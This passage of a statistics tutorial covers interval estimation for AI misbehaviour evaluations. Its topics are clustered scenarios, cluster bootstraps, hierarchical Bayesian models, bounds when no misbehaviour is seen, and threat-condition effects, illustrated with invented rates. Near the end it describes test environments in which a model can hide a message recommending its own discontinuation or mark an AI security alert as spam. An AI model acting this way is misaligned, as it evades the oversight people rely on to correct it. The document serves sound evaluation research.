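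With five scenarios, there are only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of sign flips. The pattern with no flips gives the real data, and flipping all five gives a mirror image that is equally far from zero. At least two of the 32 patterns are therefore always as extreme as the data, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/32 = 0.0625. No result from five scenarios can reach the usual 0.05 threshold in this test. With six scenarios, there are 64 patterns and the minimum p-value is 0.031.

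A 95% interval consists of every value of μ₀ that a test at the 5% level fails to reject. With five scenarios, the test can't reject any value, so the interval is 0% to 100%. If the evaluator accepts 93.75% confidence instead, the test rejects a value only when all five scenario rates lie on the same side of it. The interval then runs from the lowest observed rate, 0%, to the highest, 96%.

Some software draws each cluster's multiplier from six possible values instead of two signs, which gives 7,776 patterns for five clusters. This makes smaller p-values possible, but the information still comes from five scenario rates.

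The sign-flip test also wastes information here. Testing a population mean of 1% on the invented data gives p = 0.19, even though two of the five scenarios have rates of 60% and 96%. If the mean were 1%, at most one scenario in 60 could have a rate of 60% or more, and the chance of drawing two such scenarios among five would be below 0.3%. The p-value is much larger because the test treats deviations of +95 and −95 points as equally likely, although a rate can't be 95 points below a mean of 1%. The test assumes that scenario rates are roughly symmetric around their mean, which can't be true of a rare behaviour concentrated in a few scenarios.

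*Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* also warns that the method becomes unreliable when very few clusters receive a treatment. This could matter for an evaluator who adds a threat to one or two whole scenarios and compares them with the rest.

### Resampling scenarios, then rollouts

The ordinary cluster bootstrap is easier to program. The computer draws five scenarios at random from the evaluator's five, with replacement, so one scenario may appear twice and another not at all. It averages their rates, repeats the draw and the averaging thousands of times, and reports the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. For the invented data, the interval runs from about 3% to 70%.

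A two-stage version also redraws the rollouts inside each chosen scenario. With 100 rollouts per scenario, the standard error remains 17.1 points. With only three, redrawing can add noticeably to the variance, partly because the observed scenario rates already include chance variation from the rollouts, and redrawing counts some of it a second time. For a population claim, resampling whole scenarios and keeping their rollouts is usually enough. Resampling only the rollouts within the same five scenarios would address the fixed-set question instead.

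The bootstrap doesn't fix the problem of having few clusters. Its standard error is the same as the uncorrected clustered one, and its resamples can't include scenarios more extreme than those in the sample. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the consequences on real results from several datasets, including GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of the same school mathematics problems with changed details. He repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates and checked whether each interval contained the score on the full pool.

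| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of score (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval, which treats the 100 problems as independent, stayed about 13.5 points wide while the real variation more than tripled. The cluster bootstrap did much better but still fell short with ten templates. Those ten were spread over three difficulty levels, leaving only three or four per level to resample.

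Qiu's other dataset was SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. With 40 tasks, a bootstrap of whole repositories had 91% coverage for eight repositories, 82% for four, 53% for two and 0% for one, where every resample is identical and the interval has no width. Some of the shortfall arose because drawing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. But the intraclass correlation (ICC) within repositories was only about 0.03, so a low ICC does not make a bootstrap of two or four clusters reliable.

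### Borrowing the correlation from other data

Methods that use only the tested scenarios must estimate between-scenario variation from very few scenarios. Qiu instead takes the intraclass correlation (ρ) from a pilot or earlier results and widens the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. With the pilot's ρ of 0.74, the multiplier for ten versions per template is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. The widened intervals had coverage of 93% to 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs and 94% to 95% on SWE-bench, even when all 40 SWE-bench tasks came from one repository.

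If the hypothetical evaluator has a ρ of 0.7 from an earlier set of scenarios, the standard error is the 17.7 points calculated above, and the interval is 0% to 68%. This is narrower than the t interval because it treats ρ as known. If the 0.7 came from the same five scenarios, treating it as known would be circular, and the evaluator should use the t multiplier instead.

The earlier data also have to be large enough and similar enough to the new data. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. With pilots of six questions, his predictions of how much clustering would increase the standard deviation were mostly between 38% too low and 20% too high. He warns that his results don't show that a ρ from one model can be used for another.

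The correction also failed for the pass@16 score, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The share of scenarios in which a model misbehaves at least once in 16 rollouts is the same kind of score, so widening the interval this way may fail there too.

### Coverage in simulated evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals on simulated evaluations where they knew the true rate. CLT stands for central limit theorem, which justifies normal-distribution formulas like Miller's for large samples. For each experiment they drew 100 true rates and generated 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes, or 80,000 datasets. They then measured the coverage of each type of interval, which is how often it contained the true rate. They repeated the experiments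 with five random seeds, and the coverage figures had standard errors of about 0.001 or less.

Even with independent questions, normal intervals were too short. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, which also uses a normal approximation but can't extend below 0 or above 1, did well at all sizes, and so did a simple Bayesian interval. But the Wilson formula also assumes independent trials, so applying it to the 500 invented rollouts gives 29.6% to 37.9%, almost the same as the naive interval.

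The clustered experiments are closer to a misbehaviour test. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters with five questions in each. They drew each cluster's success rate from a beta distribution (a distribution for numbers between 0 and 1) around the overall rate. A random number, d, controlled how widely the clusters' rates spread. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), which is above 0.59 half the time under the distribution they chose for d. Results within their simulated clusters are therefore often about as strongly correlated as those within the invented scenarios.

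With few clusters, neither Miller's clustered interval nor a clustered bootstrap had the right coverage. Intervals that didn't account for the clusters, including Wilson and Clopper-Pearson, also had the wrong coverage. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size.

That comparison favours the Bayesian model somewhat, because the data were simulated from the model that the analysis assumed. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by changing the distribution of the overall rate, and by fixing the rate at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, and the Bayesian intervals still did well. But the clusters' rates always followed a beta distribution, and d always had the same distribution, so the tests don't show how well the method would work if, for example, one scenario in 50 caused all the misbehaviour.

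The clustered experiments also left out the t multiplier and the Bell-McCaffrey correction. Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method tailored to such clustered data. They did try t intervals for the difference between two models with independent questions. Coverage improved, but the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide for small samples. They call these intervals "clearly not useful", since a rate always lies between 0 and 1.

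The t interval for the invented data is also more than 100 points wide before the evaluator cuts it off at zero. That width alone is not a good reason to prefer a shorter interval. The shorter intervals here either ignore the uncertainty in the standard error or use outside information, and only outside information justifies more confidence. Bowyer and colleagues are right that the t interval is not very informative, and five scenario rates that differ this much provide little information about the population mean.

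### The methods compared on the invented data

For five scenarios, the t interval of 0% to 87% is a reasonable default, reported with the rate for each scenario. The 3% to 93% interval is safer if the evaluator suspects that a few unusual scenarios cause most of the misbehaviour. Every interval below that accounts for clustering includes all values from 3% to 67%, so accounting for clustering matters much more than which method is used to do it. There is little published guidance on the minimum number of scenarios, and Bowyer and colleagues deliberately do not give a hard threshold for the normal formulas.

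| Method | Main assumption | Interval for the population mean | Smallest reasonable number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive or Wilson | All rollouts are independent | 30% to 38% | None, unless each scenario has only one rollout |
| Clustered standard error × 1.96 | Many scenarios | 0.2% to 67% | More than 30, from the warning by Cameron and colleagues |
| t with k − 1 degrees of freedom | Scenario rates are roughly bell-shaped | 0% to 87% | No published minimum; 2 if the assumption holds, about 10 in the two-rate example |
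| Bell-McCaffrey | As for t, but allows unequal numbers of rollouts | 0% to 87% | No published minimum; same as t when numbers are equal |
| Wild cluster bootstrap with sign flips | Rates are roughly symmetric around the mean | 0% to 100% (0% to 96% at 93.75% confidence) | 6, from the count of sign patterns |
| Resampling scenarios | The sample resembles the population | 3% to 70% | About 20, from the coverage Qiu measured |
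| Naive interval widened with an outside ρ | ρ carries over from earlier data | 0% to 68% | 1 in Qiu's tests, with at least 15 sources in the pilot |
| Clopper-Pearson on scenarios above 50% | Scenarios are independent draws | 3% to 93% | Any number, but very wide when there are few |

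## Fitting a hierarchical model, including when nothing was observed

The t interval and the cluster bootstrap use only the five observed rates. A hierarchical model describes both the draw of scenarios and the rollouts within each one, and estimates them together. The Bayesian model that had the right coverage in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations was hierarchical. With five scenarios, though, the result depends partly on assumptions the analyst makes before seeing the data, and when no rollout misbehaves it depends on them almost entirely.

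### Complete, no and partial pooling

An analyst can estimate scenario A's rate in three ways. *Complete pooling* assumes that all scenarios have the same rate, so the estimate for A is the overall 33.6%. *No pooling* uses only A's 100 rollouts and gives 96%. *Partial pooling* estimates each scenario's rate by combining its own data with data from the other scenarios, weighting the two sources by how informative they are.

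The weights are easiest to derive if both stages follow bell curves. Before looking at A's rollouts, the best guess for its rate is the population mean μ, and the variance of that guess is the between-scenario variance τ². A's observed rate p̂ is a second estimate. Its variance is s²/m, where s² is the variance of a single outcome within a scenario and m is the number of rollouts. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

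estimate = (p̂ × m/s² + μ × 1/τ²) / (m/s² + 1/τ²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by τ² × s²/m turns this into

estimate = w × p̂ + (1 − w) × μ, with w = τ² / (τ² + s²/m)

Pooling hardly changes the scenario rates in the invented data, where τ² is about 0.181 and s² about 0.078. With 100 rollouts per scenario, w is 0.996, and the estimate for A moves from 96% to 95.7%. Even with five rollouts per scenario, w would be 0.92, and a scenario with misbehaviour in all five would get an estimate of about 95% instead of 100%.

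Pooling matters more when scenarios resemble each other and each has few rollouts. The weight on a scenario's own observed rate can also be written as mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], which is 0.36 for five rollouts and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.1. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 such scenarios with five rollouts each, the mean rate is 10%, and the model misbehaves in two of the five rollouts of the worst scenario. That scenario's observed rate is 40%, but its pooled estimate is 21%. Without pooling, a list of the "most dangerous" scenarios would consist largely of those whose observed rates were high by chance.

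### The logit-normal and beta-binomial models

Rates lie between 0 and 1, so a bell curve describes them poorly. The *logit-normal model* puts the bell curve on the log-odds instead:

yᵢ ~ Binomial(m, pᵢ)

log[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] = θᵢ

θᵢ ~ Normal(M, σ²)

Here yᵢ is the number of misbehaving rollouts in scenario i, and M and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds of misbehaviour across the population of scenarios. If M is zero and σ is 1, 95% of scenarios have misbehaviour rates between 12% and 88%. If σ is 3, the range is 0.3% to 99.7%.

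The *beta-binomial model* draws the rates directly from a beta distribution:

yᵢ ~ Binomial(m, pᵢ)

pᵢ ~ Beta(α, β)

The mean rate is α/(α + β), and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). Given α and β, the estimate for a scenario is (α + yᵢ)/(α + β + m), as if the evaluator had already seen α misbehaving runs and β clean ones. The weight on the scenario's own data is m/(m + α + β), the same as in the bell-curve derivation. A mean of 33.6% and a ρ of 0.7 correspond to α = 0.14 and β = 0.29. Because both values are below 1, most scenario rates lie near 0 or near 1, as in the invented data.

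The choice between the logit-normal and beta-binomial models is often practical. Pilditch uses the logit-normal in the optstop software because it proved computationally more reliable, while the beta-binomial is easier to work with by hand. Neither can represent every population, for example one in which scenarios have rates clumped near 5%, 50% and 95%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) allows for such clumps by mixing up to four beta distributions, with the number chosen by a statistical criterion. Five scenarios are too few to tell whether such clumps exist.

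The model needs another level when scenarios come in families of variants. If an evaluator writes 20 variants of each of five stories, the log-odds of misbehaviour on a variant can be the sum of M, a deviation for the story and a smaller deviation for the variant, with a separate spread for each kind of deviation. The uncertainty about new stories is still based on only five stories.

Most analysts fit these models by Bayesian methods. Before seeing the data, they choose a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities. Software then draws thousands of combinations of M, σ and the scenario rates, in proportion to how well each fits both the prior and the data. Analysts can calculate any quantity of interest for each draw, and the middle 95% of the resulting values form a 95% credible interval.

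### HiBayES and its tests

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from UK AISI for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation data. The models can have several levels, such as questions within benchmarks and benchmarks within domains. The software also compares models by estimating how well each would predict new data.

In the first test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate matched the simple average of the two domain estimates.

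Luettgau and colleagues report that ordinary standard errors were much narrower than the model's intervals and could produce overconfidence, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors on each side. The usual formula gives ordinary 95% intervals of 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as the model's. With thousands of questions per domain, partial pooling had little to improve.

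Their third test is closer to a misbehaviour evaluation. They ran four AI systems, including o1 and o3-mini, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. They ran each task ten times and varied how much reasoning o1 and o3-mini could do. On most tasks the systems either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which allows extra variation in success rates, was expected to predict new data better than an otherwise identical binomial model. If misbehaviour is similarly all-or-nothing within scenarios, that is a reason to prefer the beta-binomial there too.

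*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the HiBayES models with other methods on both kinds of data. On an agent benchmark, the estimated effects of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data under the hierarchical models than under the cluster bootstrap. This stability is welcome, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, whether or not they are accurate. NIST, the US standards agency, found that well-specified hierarchical models gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently, but required more assumptions.

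One decision rule in HiBayES is risky with few scenarios. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two systems perform equivalently if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. An evaluator with five scenarios might get an interval of 10% to 63% for one system, while a much larger test of a second system gives 20% to 25%. The two would count as equivalent under this rule, but the first system's rate could easily be twice the second's. A wide interval is evidence of too little data, and showing that two systems are equivalent requires an interval for their difference that is narrow and close to zero.

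### The population mean and the next scenario

For a population claim, the model mainly helps by giving an interval for the population mean that stays between 0% and 100%, and a prediction for a scenario nobody has written yet. The prediction is less certain than the estimated mean, because a new scenario also differs from the mean. On the bell-curve scale, with k scenarios, the variance is about τ²/k for the estimated mean and about τ² + τ²/k for the prediction.

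Fitting the logit-normal model to the invented data, with a flat prior for M and optstop's default prior for σ (exponential with mean 1), gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 63% for the population mean. The corresponding interval for the rate of a new scenario runs from about 0.01% to 99.8%, which excludes almost nothing. Probabilities for particular ranges are more useful. The new scenario's rate has about a 21% chance of being below 1% and about a 30% chance of being above 50%.

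More scenarios would narrow only the first interval by much. With 500 scenarios as varied as these five, the evaluator would know the mean to within about 4 points. The next scenario could still make the system misbehave almost never or almost always. Someone who wants to know how often a system misbehaves across many situations needs the interval for the mean. Someone about to use it in one new situation needs the prediction. (The chance that a single run of a new scenario misbehaves equals the population mean, because that run could come from any scenario in the population.)

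Converting M back to a rate gives the rate of the median scenario, which is neither of these. The median scenario's rate is about 15% here, while the estimated mean rate is about 33%. The mean is higher because a minority of scenarios have very high rates. An analyst who fits a logit-normal model and converts only the intercept, the software's name for M, could report less than half the average misbehaviour rate.

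The fitted distribution also predicts what happens over many runs. If a scenario's rate is p, the chance of at least one misbehaviour in 60 runs is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰, and the model averages this over the population of scenarios. Tironi and colleagues tested such predictions on mathematics and science questions, using five trials per question to predict scores that depend on up to 60 attempts. Measured against estimates based on 80 trials, the average error was between 1.4 and 6.6 points, depending on the dataset. Using each question's observed rate instead gave an average error of 12.9 to 14.8 points. On a set of only 30 questions, the model's 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide, because they included the uncertainty from having so few questions.

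### Why the prior on the spread matters with five scenarios

Each scenario gives information about the average, M, but only the differences between scenarios give information about the spread, σ, and five scenarios provide just four independent differences. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows how much the prior on σ can matter when there are so few scenarios.

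His example is a set of experiments on coaching for the SAT, a university admission test, in eight schools. With a uniform prior on the standard deviation between schools, the data supported values from zero to about 20 points, with a thin tail above that. The inverse-gamma prior, a common alternative at the time, was supposed to be uninformative but put most of its probability in a narrow range of small values, and the result closely followed the prior. When Gelman kept only the first three schools, the uniform prior also failed, because it left substantial probability on unrealistically large spreads. A half-Cauchy prior, which favours moderate values but declines slowly, removed much of this tail.

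Gelman recommends starting with a uniform prior unless there are fewer than about five groups, and he worries that it overestimates the spread even with four or five. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, later argued that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default. A 2018 post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, favoured a half-normal prior, which is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero.

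In the bell-curve model, the choice of prior for τ affects the interval much more with five scenarios than with 50. If the evaluator knew the five true rates exactly and used a flat prior for the mean, a uniform prior on the logarithm of τ would reproduce the t interval, 33.6% plus or minus 53 points. A uniform prior on τ would give plus or minus 70 points. With 50 scenarios, the second interval would be only about 1% wider than the first.

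For the logit-normal model, the table compares four priors on σ, all with a flat prior on M. The figures are approximate.

| Prior on σ | 95% interval for the population mean | Chance that a new scenario's rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 17% to 40% | Practically zero |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 10% to 54% | 5% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 10% to 63% | 21% |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 10% to 68% | 33% |

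Luettgau and colleagues used the first prior for the spread between domains and the second for the spread between GAIA tasks. Neither would do much harm to their results, because they had thousands of questions per domain and 165 tasks. With five scenarios, the first prior is a serious mistake. It allows so little variation that the model places 95% of new scenarios' rates between about 7% and 58%, although the rates for scenarios A, D and E are 96%, 2% and 0%.

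The other three priors give fairly similar intervals for the mean but very different predictions for a new scenario. All three are defensible, so the evaluator should report results under more than one. It also helps to simulate scenario rates from the prior before fitting the model and check whether they look plausible, as Luettgau and colleagues recommend. A prior that almost never produces a scenario like A or E is a poor choice for a misbehaviour test.

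A strong prior can produce the conclusion by itself. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives an example in which two AI models take three tests. Both score exactly 50% on the tests with 10,000 and 20,000 questions. On the third, which has 200 questions, model A gets 100 right and model B gets 115. A bootstrap interval for A's average score minus B's runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points, so it doesn't show which is better. A beta-binomial model gives an interval from −2.1 to −0.3 points, which favours B.

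Longjohn and colleagues present this as an advantage of the Bayesian model, because B is slightly better in their simulation. But their prior carries as much weight as about 4,000 questions per test, and is centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B. It therefore favours B on every test before either model has answered a question, including the two tests on which they then score exactly the same. An evaluator with real data wouldn't know whether the prior favoured the better model.

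### When all 500 rollouts are clean

Suppose instead that the system had not misbehaved in any of the 500 rollouts. If these were independent draws from the population, the 95% upper bound on the misbehaviour rate would be

1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

At any higher rate, the chance of 500 clean runs would be below 5%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of clean runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* traces this approximation, known as the rule of three, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

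The 0.6% bound also holds for the fixed-set claim, even if the five scenarios have different rates, because for a given average rate, unequal rates make 500 clean runs less likely than equal rates do. For a single scenario with 100 clean runs, the bound is about 3%.

For the population claim, the evaluator has to allow for the chance that the sample missed the scenarios that elicit misbehaviour. Suppose that in a share q of all scenarios, the system misbehaves often enough that 100 runs would almost certainly reveal it. A rate of 5% is enough, because 100 runs would then show the behaviour at least once 99.4% of the time. The chance that none of the five sampled scenarios belongs to this share is (1 − q)⁵, which falls to 5% when q is about 45%. The clean result is therefore compatible with up to about 45% of scenarios eliciting the behaviour. Running each scenario 1,000 times would reveal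 much lower rates of misbehaviour, but the upper limit on q would still be about 45%. To bring that limit below 5%, the evaluator would need 59 independently drawn scenarios, all clean.

Reviewers found no spontaneous sabotage in UK AISI's 297 sabotage scenarios. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 1% if all 297 are independent draws. If they came from 20 independent motivations (the invented number used earlier) and scenarios with the same motivation always gave the same result, the limit would be 14%.

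The clustered standard error is useless when no run misbehaves. All five scenario rates are zero, so the standard error is zero and the t interval runs from 0% to 0%. The cluster bootstrap gives the same interval because every resample consists of scenarios with no misbehaviour. If one of the 500 runs misbehaves, the t interval still reaches only to about 0.8%, because its width is based on the small observed spread between scenarios, which is weak evidence that all scenarios are safe.

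A beta-binomial model gives a usable bound only if the analyst assumes a value of ρ. The table shows the highest mean rate of misbehaviour at which there is still at least a 5% chance of seeing none in five scenarios with 100 rollouts each.

| Assumed ρ | 95% upper bound on the population mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 34% |
| 1 | 45% |

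The evaluator can't tell from the clean runs which row applies. A Bayesian analysis replaces the single value with a prior, but the result still depends on that prior. With uniform priors on both the mean rate and ρ, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about a quarter. But a prior that looks vague for α and β can assume almost no clustering. For their analysis of VTAB, a benchmark of image tasks, Longjohn and colleagues gave α and β each an exponential prior with a mean of 10,000, to allow for a wide range of values. Because ρ is 1/(α + β + 1), this implies a typical ρ of about 1 in 20,000 and practically identical scenarios. Using the same prior for the 500 clean rollouts would bring the upper bound back to 0.6%.

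Putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent runs avoids the model but can give a different bound. At ρ = 0.7 the effective size is 7.1, which would give an upper bound of 34% instead of the beta-binomial's 19%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* advises against this shortcut because the exact formula is for a whole number of independent trials. It recommends a beta-binomial model or generalised estimating equations, a regression method that allows for correlated outcomes. Generalised estimating equations don't help when every outcome is zero, because their standard errors usually come from the same between-cluster variation that the clustered formula uses.

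An evaluator who observes no misbehaviour can instead report two bounds that need no assumption about ρ. The average rate across these five scenarios is at most 0.6%, and the behaviour might still appear in up to 45% of similar scenarios. An evaluator who reports a bound on the population mean between these values should also state the ρ or prior it assumes. Data from other systems that do misbehave in such scenarios could suggest a value for ρ, although ρ changes with how common the behaviour is.

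### Four flagged prompts in the Claude 2 model card

A published count can be hard to interpret even when it isn't zero. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that, in a test with 328 harmful prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses this result to show what happens when the unit of analysis is unclear.

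If the prompt is the unit, the rate is 4 out of 328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. That interval treats the prompts as independent draws, so it would be too narrow if some were paraphrases of each other. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Users receive single responses, so a claim about deployment needs the share of responses that were harmful, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

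If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. The card mentions that for one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were affected. This suggests clustering, because responses to that prompt were far more likely to be harmful than responses to most others. That figure alone isn't enough to estimate ρ, but the number of harmful responses to each of the four prompts would have been enough.

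## Estimating the effect of a condition across scenarios

Evaluators often want to know what makes a model misbehave, as well as how often it does so. They usually run each scenario in two versions that differ in one feature, such as whether the model reads an email announcing its replacement. The difference between the two misbehaviour rates estimates the effect of that feature. But the email may matter a great deal in one scenario and not at all in another, so the average effect depends on which scenarios the evaluator wrote.

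### What cancels out of the comparison

Scenario i has a true rate of pᵢ without the threat and pᵢ + δᵢ with it. Subtracting the first rate from the second removes the baseline pᵢ and leaves δᵢ, the effect of the threat in that scenario.

Across the population of scenarios, the effects have a mean, δ, which the evaluator wants to estimate, and a variance, ω². With k scenarios and m rollouts of each version, the average difference has the variance

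Var = (1/k) × [ω² + (s₁² + s₀²)/m]

Here s₁² and s₀² are the average run-to-run variances within a scenario, with and without the threat. As with a single rate, only adding scenarios can shrink the between-scenario part, ω²/k.

Medical trials have the same structure when several hospitals each give both treatments. *The Opioid Analgesic Reduction Study (OARS)*, which compared painkillers after surgery, gives the variance of the difference at one site as 2σ²(1 − r)/m, where σ² is the variance of one patient's response, r is the correlation between patients at the same site, and m is the number of patients per treatment. At r = 0.7, comparing patients within a site removes 70% of the variance. The formula leaves out variation in the treatment effect between sites. *Extending the I-squared statistic to describe treatment effect heterogeneity* proposes a model that includes it, giving each site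 its own baseline and treatment effect. *Accounting for treatment by center interaction in sample size determinations*, which planned a trial of a device to prevent premature birth, found that the required number of patients rose with the variation between sites and fell with the number of sites. Its main plan had 80 sites.

### A control arm for the invented data

Suppose all 500 rollouts in the invented example contained a threat of replacement. The evaluator then runs each scenario another 100 times without the threat.

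| Scenario (invented data) | With threat | Without threat | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 56% | 40 |
| B | 60% | 35% | 25 |
| C | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| D | 2% | 0% | 2 |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average | 33.6% | 19.2% | 14.4 |

The quickest test pools the rollouts and compares 168 misbehaving runs out of 500 with 96 out of 500. The standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, which gives z = 5.2 and a p-value below one in a million. But this test treats all 1,000 runs as independent, so its standard error is wrong both for claims about these five scenarios and for claims about scenarios in general.

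For these five scenarios alone, applying the fixed-set formula to all ten observed rates gives a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval of about 11 to 18 points. The evaluator can confidently say that the threat raises the average rate across them.

For a claim about scenarios of this kind, the data consist of five differences. Their standard deviation is 17.4 points, so the standard error of their average is 17.4/√5, or 7.8 points. The t statistic is 14.4/7.8, or about 1.85, with 4 degrees of freedom. That gives a p-value of about 0.14 and a 95% interval from −7 to 36 points, so the evaluator can't rule out that threats have no average effect across the population. The sign-flip test gives a similar p-value of 0.125. Its symmetry assumption is easier to defend here than it was for misbehaviour rates, because a difference can be negative.

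The data also clearly support the narrower claim that a threat can increase misbehaviour in at least one situation, because the difference in scenario A is 40 points with a standard error of about 5.

Using the same scenarios in both conditions still made the estimate much more precise. If the evaluator had written five scenarios with the threat and five different ones without it, and had observed the same ten rates, the standard error would have been 22 points. More rollouts of the shared scenarios would add little precision, since run-to-run variation makes up only 6% of the variance. Even unlimited rollouts would leave a standard error of 7.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of this size, the evaluator would need about 14 scenarios, assuming the effect varied as much as it does here.

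### Varying intercepts and varying slopes

With several conditions, evaluators usually fit a regression instead of subtracting rates by hand. For yes/no outcomes it describes the log-odds:

log-odds of misbehaviour = (M + aᵢ) + (β + bᵢ) × x

Here x is 1 with the threat and 0 without it, M is the average log-odds without the threat, and β is the average effect. The term aᵢ gives scenario i its own baseline, and bᵢ gives it its own effect. A *varying-intercept model* includes aᵢ but sets every bᵢ to zero. A *varying-slope model* includes both and estimates how much the effects differ between scenarios.

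Setting every bᵢ to zero means assuming that the threat multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by the same factor, the odds ratio, in every scenario. Every rollout then adds information about that factor, so the standard error keeps shrinking as rollouts accumulate, even with only five scenarios.

Fitting a varying-intercept model to the invented data gives an odds ratio of about 4.5, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 7. But the observed odds ratio is 19 in scenario A, 2.8 in B and 2.1 in C. A t interval on the five scenarios' log odds ratios, which lets the effect vary, runs from 0.9 to 13. (This is a rough calculation. D and E had no misbehaviour without the threat, so it adds half a run to every count to make the odds ratios finite.)

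Some effects vary on one scale but not on another. If a threat doubled the odds in every scenario, it would raise a rate of 35% by 17 points but a rate of 5% by only 4.5 points. A varying-intercept model on the log-odds would then be correct, even though the effect in percentage points would vary. Scenarios like E count as having no effect in an average of percentage-point differences, but they provide almost no information in a regression on the log-odds, so the estimated odds ratio mostly describes scenarios in which the model sometimes misbehaves.

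*Conclusions beyond support* (Schielzeth and Forstmeier, 2008) warned ecologists about this use of varying intercepts. Researchers who measured the same animals repeatedly often believed that giving each animal its own intercept dealt with all the dependence in the data. The paper showed that the resulting estimates are overconfident if the animals also differ in how they respond to the variable under study.

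Ignoring variation in an effect can make its standard error much too small. *Bias and inference from misspecified mixed‐effect models in stepped wedge trial analysis* simulated trials in which groups of patients switch to a new treatment at different times. When the treatment's effect varied between groups, the standard model, which assumes a constant effect, gave a standard error about a quarter of the one from a model that let the effect vary. When neither the effect nor the change over time varied between groups, the confidence intervals from all the models had the right coverage.

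Psychologists disagree about how many varying effects to include. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, recommended including every one that the design justifies. An evaluator who runs every scenario in both conditions would therefore include a varying slope. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, questioned this advice. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* summarises their argument that the fullest model can lose a lot of statistical power when some of the effects hardly vary. Very complex models may also fail to converge, meaning the software can't settle on an answer.

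This objection seems weak for an evaluator who studies one threat, because the model needs only one extra quantity: how much the threat's effect varies across scenarios. Leaving it out risks a false claim about new scenarios. The objection is much stronger for a study with a dozen conditions and only a few scenarios.

### Twelve factors in the UK AISI study

*Propensity Inference*, the study in which Järviniemi and colleagues took precautions against circular analysis, is such a case. Their 11 environments give a model a chance at what they call unsanctioned behaviour, which broadly means acting on its own in ways that people would disapprove of. In one, a model that sorts Slack messages for a chief executive can hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the model. In another, a spam filter can classify a security alert about an AI as spam.

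They called six of their 12 factors strategic, because these should matter to a system that pursues goals of its own:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the model is under threat
- whether a human will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is private

The non-strategic factors include instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date when the story is set.

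The software drew each factor's value independently of the others, so every run provides information about all the factors. An environment with all 12 factors has about 7.4 million possible combinations of values, so few runs would have been exact repeats. The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and a judge model classified 132,669 of them, or 21%, as unsanctioned.

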